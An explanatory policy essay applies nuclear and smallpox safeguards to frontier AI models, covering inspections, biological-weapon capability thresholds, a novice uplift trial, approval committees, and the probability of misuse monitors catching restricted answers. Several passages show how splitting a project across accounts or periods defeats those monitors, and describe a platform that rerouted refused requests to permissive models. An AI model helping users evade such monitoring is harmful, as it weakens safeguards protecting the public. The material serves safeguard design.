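In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised part of a developer's safety case, the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other objections, it said that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR made its criticism public, but no rule required Anthropic to act on it. METR's position was similar to that of WHO inspectors, who can publish a fault at a smallpox repository but cannot close the laboratory.

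The European Commission could do more, because it can fine a developer or take a model off the market. But a company could respond by leaving Europe and keep using the model elsewhere. The US government acted faster in June, when it responded to a weakness in Anthropic's filters with export controls. It had no agreed scale matching penalties to faults, so developers could not have known beforehand which findings would lead to export controls. If an inspectorate's findings went to the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers.

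Some faults would also be impossible to correct. IAEA inspectors can remeasure nuclear material after a seal breaks, but no later inspection can establish that nobody copied a model's weights during a gap in the access log. Changing every password would not restore that certainty. A gap in the records therefore deserves a more serious response for weights than for plutonium, even if nothing seems to be missing.

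Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but an employee who saw the dismissals might hesitate to tell an inspector about a missing log. An inspection agreement could protect staff who answer inspectors' questions, which the companies' own rules for handling secrets will not do by themselves.

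### Models that nobody declared

Inspectors who examined every declared model perfectly could still miss an undeclared one in a government laboratory or a stolen copy in a criminal's basement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that present methods can find a large data centre, but that nobody knows whether they still work for a site the size of one rack. Inspectors therefore have a fair chance of detecting an undeclared effort to train a leading model, but a much smaller chance of detecting a copy running on a single rack.

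The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes a set amount of computing, but a developer who meant to hide a model would not send the notice. The IAEA has the same problem with undeclared plants. Baker points out that the IAEA relies on national intelligence agencies for tips about suspicious sites, which it then investigates. Even with a good tip, AI inspectors might find only ordinary servers that the owner had already erased.

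Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate could limit its conclusions to what it could check. It could report that declared models were where they should be and that it had found no undeclared data centre above a stated size. But it would have no basis for saying that a country held no undeclared copy of a model.

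## Quantity and time limits for detecting misuse of a guarded model

Inspectors with full access to a guarded model's records would still have to decide what counts as a serious loss. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses one planning figure for how much missing material matters and another for how soon inspectors must detect the loss. For separated plutonium, these are 8 kilograms and one month. Neither figure is easy to adapt to a model's answers.

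### Why answers have no common unit

Eight kilograms of plutonium is a usable planning figure because two lots of 4 kilograms make 8, whoever holds them. A model's answers can't be added up this way. A second copy of an answer doesn't help someone who has the first. The same paragraph may be useless to a virologist who already knew it and to a beginner who can't act on it, but decisive for a student somewhere in between. And a wrong answer may set a project back by months.

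Length is no guide either. One word that steers someone away from a dead end may help more than a textbook chapter.

A custodian could assign points to a model's answers according to their subject, much as the IAEA sets different significant quantities for plutonium and uranium. But the points would start from experts' guesses about what an unknown person still needs to learn, rather than from the physics of the material, as the IAEA's quantities do.

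### Thresholds for whole models

Developers avoid this problem by rating the model instead of its answers. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can give real help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1.

These levels determine which safeguards a model gets, but they are coarse. In an October summary of its recent models, Anthropic (2026) assigned CB-1 to both the small, fast Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, then its most capable model on general release. It gave Opus broader biology filters than Haiku, so in practice it already needed a finer scale. A rating for the whole model also doesn't measure how much help any one user has had from it.

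Anthropic also treats doubt differently at the two levels. Its approach to CB-1 resembles that of the IAEA, which sets its significant quantity by what it cannot rule out, so uncertainty favours caution. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the CB-1 threshold, and assumes that its leading models do. For CB-2, it judged with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 fell short, and did not assume that the model passed. The broader filters on biology research are a partial precaution.

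The CB-2 decision rests largely on expert opinion. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject did not notice. Anthropic has a numerical marker for a different danger, the automation of AI research. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent on an internal engineering test, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8. Anthropic's summary gives no such number for weapons. In an independent review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests. Anthropic skipped such tests for Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier.

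A developer can also change its own threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic narrowed CB-2 in the first half of 2026. The earlier wording covered a model that could significantly help people develop new weapons, while the later wording covers only one that can substitute for scarce experts. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but still placed it below CB-2. The model might have met the earlier threshold. The narrower wording makes sense if a shortage of experts is what holds back new weapons, but Mowshowitz doubts that this is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic changed its threshold within months, while the IAEA has kept its significant quantities despite decades of criticism.

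### A trial in a laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift more directly by giving a model to some people but not others and comparing what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, working with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

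Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hurt or helped.

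Other results favoured the models slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group. Even that gap could plausibly be chance. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62.

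The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and both groups did far worse. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the real danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a criminal group would have to obtain. But they were beginners, and a more experienced user might get more from the same model. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Errors that only an expert would notice, like those Anthropic found in Opus 5.5, are a serious handicap for a beginner,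 and participants in the trial often received wrong genetic sequences from the models.

People in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the sessions they attended. Those who used the models more heavily were not detectably better at growing cells, so a count of answers would have been a poor measure of anyone's progress.

A regulator still can't set a limit from measured uplift alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year attempt a weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. That averages 0.1 successes a year. An uplift of 1.4 raises the average to 0.14, and an uplift of 2.6 raises it to 0.26. If the chance without AI is ten times smaller, so are all three results. The regulator would need to know how many people try and how often they succeed without AI, and nobody has good figures for either. If it followed the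 IAEA's rule of planning for what it cannot exclude, it would use the 2.6 and would have to revise that figure for each new generation of models.

### A deadline for noticing

Time is easier to carry over than quantity. In place of the IAEA's conversion time, a custodian could estimate how long someone would need to get from a particular answer to a usable weapon. The IAEA defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon, so each step has its own deadline. Any response also takes time:

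deadline for noticing = time left until a usable weapon − time needed to respond

With an invented response time of 30 days, the deadlines might be:

| What the answer helps with | Time left until a usable weapon | Deadline for noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Early planning | 180 days | 150 days |
| The middle of the laboratory work | 60 days | 30 days |
| The last step | 20 days | None: noticing comes too late |

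The custodian has to withhold answers of the last kind from the start. Cochran raised the same difficulty about plutonium metal. Computer code for attacking a network leaves even less time to detect misuse, because it can do harm as soon as someone runs it.

The trial suggests that biological work leaves more time to detect misuse. After eight weeks in an already equipped laboratory, 73 of the 77 people with AI had not finished the three central tasks. But these people were beginners, and the IAEA's conversion times assume a well-prepared state. An equally cautious custodian would assume a skilled user with a laboratory ready, and would set a much shorter deadline. The deadline may also shrink as models improve, since the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner than the internet group.

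Unlike stolen uranium, a forbidden answer cannot be recovered once someone has read it, so detecting it is useful only for what it allows others to do next. The custodian can close the account, refuse the remaining questions, and warn DNA suppliers and other AI developers. The police can investigate what the person has been buying. These measures work only while the person's project has steps left, so detection at the fifth answer is much more useful than at the fortieth.

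### Forty restricted answers

An invented example shows how quantity and time work together. Suppose that a weapons project needs 40 restricted answers, meaning answers that the rules forbid but the filters have let through. A separate monitor reads released answers and flags each restricted one with a probability of 5 per cent. If the flags are independent, the chance that the monitor raises at least one over the whole project is

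1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

and the chance of at least two is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ − (40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹) ≈ 60 per cent

A monitor that misses 19 restricted answers out of 20 therefore has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the project. That is comparable to some detection probabilities used in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA gives the example of an inspection of fresh fuel designed to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting items missing all or most of their material.

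The chances are lower if the alarm has to come early. By the twentieth answer, when the project is half finished, the chance of at least one flag is 64 per cent and the chance of at least two is 26 per cent. A custodian who waits for a second flag will usually not have received it by then.

The assumption that answers are flagged independently is also optimistic. Suppose the monitor flags 10 per cent of restricted answers on half of all projects and none on the other half, because it handles some subjects badly. It still flags 5 per cent on average, but the chance of at least one flag on a project chosen at random falls from 87 to 49 per cent. A scale that always reads high causes the same problem in a plutonium plant, and the remedy is similar: the custodian has to test the monitor on every subject it is supposed to cover.

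### A thousand reviews a day

Waiting for a second flag can make sense because some flags are false alarms. If people send the model a million harmless queries a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it will raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people.

If the million queries also included ten that drew restricted answers, the monitor would flag one of those every two days on average. About one in 2,000 of the cases reviewers saw would be genuine. Frequent false alarms may have made the guards at Y-12 complacent, and the same could happen to these reviewers.

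The IAEA gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitably low false-alarm rate for its statistical tests. That rate is manageable because a plant closes its material balance only about once a year. If a guarded model received a million queries a day and each was tested, the same rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day to review.

Reviewing only people who collect two flags in a month would greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose the million queries a day come from 300,000 people who each ask 100 questions a month. The chance that an innocent person collects two false flags in a month is about 0.5 per cent. Reviewers would have about 1,400 people to look into each month, or 47 a day, instead of 1,000 separate flags a day. However, the custodian's chance of noticing the 40-answer project would fall from 87 per cent to 60 per cent.

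### Why the records have to be pooled

The two-flag rule works only if both flags end up in the same file. Suppose that the 40 answers go evenly to 20 accounts, and the custodian judges each account alone. An account with two restricted answers sets off the alarm only if the monitor flags both, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The chance that any of the 20 accounts does so is

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

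The monitor is no worse than before and still raises two flags on average. They are simply in different files, where each looks like an ordinary false alarm. Dividing the records by time has a similar though milder effect:

| How the custodian judges the 40 answers | Alarm rule | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All together | One flag | 87% |
| All together | Two flags | 60% |
| In four periods of ten answers, each judged alone | Two flags in one period | 30% |
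| In 20 accounts of two answers, each judged alone | Two flags in one account | 5% |

The nuclear counterpart is protracted diversion. To detect it, the IAEA checks the total for the whole balance period and the running total across successive periods. Its inspection goal has separate parts for slow and abrupt diversion, and a custodian of a guarded model would need both. A quick check on each answer would catch the plainly dangerous ones, and a slower check on the pooled record would look for answers that matter only in combination.

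Pooling too widely, on the other hand, can hide misuse among false flags. Suppose a research institute's staff ask 10,000 legitimate questions a month and trigger an average of ten false flags. To keep the chance of a false alarm about the institute below 1 per cent a month, the custodian would have to wait for 19 flags before raising an alarm. Even if the 40-answer project took place within one month, it would add only two flags on average, and the chance of an alarm would be about 4 per cent. A large reprocessing plant has the same difficulty detecting missing plutonium.

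The most useful file therefore covers a single project and every account that works on it. To build one, the custodian has to know who its users are and what they are working on. Anthropic's vetted Mythos customers could reasonably supply that information, but an anonymous public could not. Developers would also have to compare flags, since a project that uses two companies' models splits its record between them. Competitors have good commercial reasons to object to this sharing, and their customers have even stronger reasons to object.

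### The price in privacy

A record of a person's questions may reveal an illness, an unpublished discovery or a political worry, whereas a plutonium account reveals little about anyone's private life. Pooling makes the record more revealing because it links questions that the person asked in different places. Governments could demand the pooled record for other purposes, and thieves could steal it. A file of restricted answers would also be dangerous, and would need guarding as carefully as the model, because it would bring together the material that the custodian was trying to keep apart.

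Legitimate scientists would bear most of the burden of false alarms, because harmless questions about cooking will set off few of them. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 1,000 false flags in a million harmless questions. If all of them fell on 10,000 biology questions, the monitor would flag one in ten of those. Vaccine researchers might reasonably move their work to a less closely watched model, which would leave the custodian with less to monitor and the public no safer.

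Some customers already object to developers keeping their data. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude Opus 5* welcomed that model because it came without the 30-day data retention that Anthropic required for Fable, and said this requirement was why Fable had no score on ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test. One comment is thin evidence of how common the objection is, but it shows that retention can drive away users who have nothing to do with weapons.

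A custodian can reduce the intrusion by deleting ordinary queries quickly and keeping only the flags and the answers that caused them. In the example, it would keep 1,000 of each day's million queries. Those records are enough to apply the two-flag rule over a long project, but an improved monitor could not search the deleted queries for anything the old one had missed.

Pooled records work best for a small group of vetted users who agree to them in return for fuller access. If such a group asked 10,000 questions a day, the custodian could use a more sensitive monitor, because even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean only 100 reviews a day. If the added sensitivity raised the chance of flagging a restricted answer from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of two flags by the tenth answer would be 62 per cent. That is slightly better than the weaker monitor achieves over all 40 answers, and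 the project would still have three-quarters of its questions unasked.

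## Approval committees for research with a guarded model

A custodian can interpret a user's questions more easily if someone has approved the user and the project. The WHO's variola committee already reviews projects this way. A similar committee could decide who may use a guarded model and for what purpose, but it could not read every question.

### Ten proposals and 2.4 million questions

In 2018 the variola committee assessed ten proposals. Suppose that a guarded model serves 500 biology projects, each with 12 researchers who ask 20 questions a day on 20 working days a month. Beginners in the Massachusetts laboratory trial used their models at a similar rate. The monthly total is

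500 × 12 × 20 × 20 = 2.4 million questions

If an expert spent 15 minutes on each question, the work would take 600,000 hours a month, enough to occupy about 4,000 people.

The committee would therefore have to approve whole projects and leave most questions to software. An automatic filter would let routine questions through, block forbidden ones and send a defined class to human reviewers. If that class made up 1 per cent of all questions and each took half an hour to review, about 80 full-time reviewers could handle it, which a large developer or a government could afford.

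The hard part is defining which requests a committee should review. Anthropic's filters already follow written rules, which the company revised with advice from outside experts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) distinguishes clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, clearly harmless requests, and very likely harmless requests that the filter still blocks as a safety margin. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Under a committee system, an approved scientist's dual-use question would go to a person instead of a weaker model.

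### Grading tools, people and data

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes a grading system for specialized tools such as protein and DNA models. It draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and distinguishes downloading a model from querying it on the developer's computers.

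| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may query it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus common in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
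| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The developer checks a user's contact details and affiliation with a suitable institution to establish that the user is legitimate. Users who must give a reason also undergo a stricter identity check, perhaps by video call, and must show a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer looks at grant papers and may contact a colleague who knows the plans. When an ordered sequence resembles a pathogen's, DNA companies often ask for more, including a biosafety officer's signature.

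Under this scheme, someone querying even the riskiest tool needs a reason but not an approved project. That may be enough for a tool that does one job. But a general-purpose model can go from trial statistics to virus design in a single conversation, so the variola committee's practice of approving projects suits it better.

The scheme is still largely untested. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that nobody has established best practices for assigning risk levels. A month after they published the scheme, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organization would next define the tiers more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

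Others want to grade the data as well. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats NTI's framework and an article in *Science* on governing biological data as complementary. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to grade the data and tools on its Pandemic Preparedness Engine by their potential for misuse. The platform is for researchers, vaccine manufacturers and health officials.

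### What developers ask of applicants

AI developers already run their own approval schemes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form with contract terms, requires an organization to prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. The form asks applicants to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their staff, such as regular access reviews, and a named person to oversee access. They must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

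OpenAI has a separate scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. According to Axios, the scheme is for organizations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. OpenAI first released the model in April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announces that eligible organizations worldwide can apply from 11 September.

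Anthropic took longer to open a regular way to apply for access. In June it had no clear timeline for a standard programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By November, life scientists could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology filters, and security teams could apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

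OpenAI's scheme already resembles project approval because it limits customers to the uses in their approved applications. But the company makes the decision itself, and approvals have no expiry date under its terms.

### A vaccine project from application to expiry

Suppose a university team of 12 wants a guarded model's help with a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. In its application, the team names its researchers, funder and laboratory, and lists the kinds of questions it expects to ask.

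The committee would first ask whether the team could use a public model instead, as the variola committee asks whether a project needs live virus. The team would reply that public models refuse its questions about how the virus it studies escapes immunity. Reviewers would then confirm the grant with the funder, ask the university's biosafety officer about the laboratory, and approve the project for 18 months. Each researcher would get a personal account.

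| Question | What happens |
|---|---|
| How many volunteers does the trial need? | The model answers at once |
| Does the vaccine match the strains now circulating? | The model answers, and the system adds the exchange to the project's file |
| Which changes in the virus would let it escape the vaccine? | A reviewer reads the question and the draft answer |
| What would make the virus spread more easily? | The model refuses |

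The question about escaping the vaccine is dual-use because a vaccine designer and an attacker would both want the answer. The reviewer might allow the model to assess variants that scientists have already found in patients, but not to propose new ones. If the team sent reviewers 1 per cent of its questions, they would receive about 48 a month.

In the ninth month, the team wants to add a second virus and a commercial partner. The committee treats this as a new application so that the work cannot expand under an old approval, as smallpox research did at Birmingham.

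After 18 months the accounts close automatically. To renew them, the team has to report what it learned and explain what it still needs the guarded model for. By then it has asked about 86,400 questions, so the committee reads a sample of them and compares it with the application. The custodian must keep the project's file until this review is done. Under Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days for Mythos models, the committee would see only the project's last month.

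### Answers that nobody expected

A committee approving a project cannot know what the team will learn from the model a year later. A project's purpose is an imperfect guide to its results, since research on dangerous substances can lead to medicines. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Work that looks harmless can also produce a dangerous result.

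Reviewers of a guarded model can read its answer before the scientist does, whereas the variola committee must approve an experiment before anyone knows the outcome. This helps only if the filter sends the reviewers the right questions and they recognize a dangerous answer. The reviewers would also see an unusual number of dangerous answers, so the custodian would have to vet and monitor them too.

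### Scientists who pass the checks

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they intended harm. Vetting programmes look for people with this profile.

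One user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making chikungunya more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military institute. The request came through an intermediary platform that bypassed regional restrictions and sent requests Claude refused to more permissive models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities.

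Carter and Butchello suggest grant papers as evidence of a legitimate project, but a dishonest applicant could have a model write them. The committee should therefore get its evidence directly from the funder and the institution. Even that would not expose a government funding a weapons programme under civilian cover, as the Soviet Union did.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its strongest models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help. These accounts come from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check them.

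The risk from approved users grows with their number. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing access in a year, the chance of at least one case among the 6,000 people in the 500 projects would be

1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

With 50 projects and 600 people, it would be about 6 per cent. The custodian still has to monitor questions after approval, but can learn more from them by comparing each person's questions with the project that person described. Approval does little to prevent leaks, since an approved scientist can repeat an answer to anyone.

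### The cost of waiting

Delaying research that would save lives can lead to deaths. Suppose five of the vaccine team's questions each stop the laboratory for three days while reviewers decide, adding 15 days to the project. If the vaccine would prevent ten deaths a day, the delay leads to 150 deaths.

Some researchers already bear this loss because the filters hold up their work. In August 2026, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial work.

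Some of this delay is avoidable. Reviewers could work every day, unlike a committee that meets once a year, and answer within a fixed time. In an outbreak, they could put vaccine projects first. They could also approve a set of related questions at once, so that the team would not have to stop for each one. But missing a deadline should not count as approval, because an overloaded office would then release the answers that most needed review. Whether the remaining delay is worthwhile depends on how much misuse the reviews prevent, and nobody can measure that well.

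### Renewing the work of colleagues

A committee needs experts, and experts in a small field often know the applicants or do similar research. They may consider the next project worthwhile for the same reasons they chose the field. The variola committee's routine renewals offer some support for this worry. In 2021, it recommended continuing the approved projects and noted that the programme was meeting its objectives.

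There is also a good case that the extensions were justified. Regulators approved the smallpox antivirals more than 20 years after the Assembly first agreed to destroy the virus. According to WHO, the European Union also approved one of them, tecovirimat, for mpox and cowpox. Several regulators had approved a modern smallpox vaccine for mpox. CDC and its partners had four new antibody mixtures that seemed to work against both forms of the virus they tested, and a rapid test for variola had given promising results.

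The antivirals justify the extensions better than the vaccines do, since most committee members saw a continuing need for live virus in developing drugs but not vaccines. The committee also recommended work on diagnostic tests that scientists could validate without live virus, which would reduce the need for its own approvals. Its record therefore does not show mindless renewal. But a useful programme can continue too long, and the committee's success in producing drugs does not show that it would recognize when to stop.

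For a guarded model, a different panel, with most members from outside the applicant's field, could decide renewals. It could also ask whether the team can now do the work with a model that anyone can download. If open models keep trailing the best closed ones by only a few months, the answer after 18 months might often be yes. A team that wanted a newer guarded model instead would have to explain what that model added.

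### Appeals and published refusals

OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion" and describe no appeal. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers credit to use its models. Anthropic screens applications for biosecurity concerns, and the programme's rules make its decisions "final and binding".

A developer may also compete with the scientists it vets. Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory and announced plans to run early-stage drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has turned away a rival for commercial reasons, but a rejected company could not easily find out whether that was why.

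An appeal against a refusal should go to people who work for neither the developer nor the applicant's competitors. A government could appoint them, or several governments could do so jointly if the model has users abroad. The reviewers would need to see the disputed question and the reasons for the refusal, and the applicant should not receive the answer until they decide.

Publishing refusals is harder, because a detailed list of forbidden questions would show an attacker where to look. Complete secrecy also causes problems, as the variola committee's unexplained refusals showed. Anthropic's September report described the blocked research in general terms but withheld the specific techniques. A committee could make a similar compromise by publishing the field, the rule it applied and the vote, and giving the full reasons only to the applicant and the appeal panel.

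An approval committee could publish how many applications it refused from each kind of institution. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The figures would show whether the committee was favouring them too.
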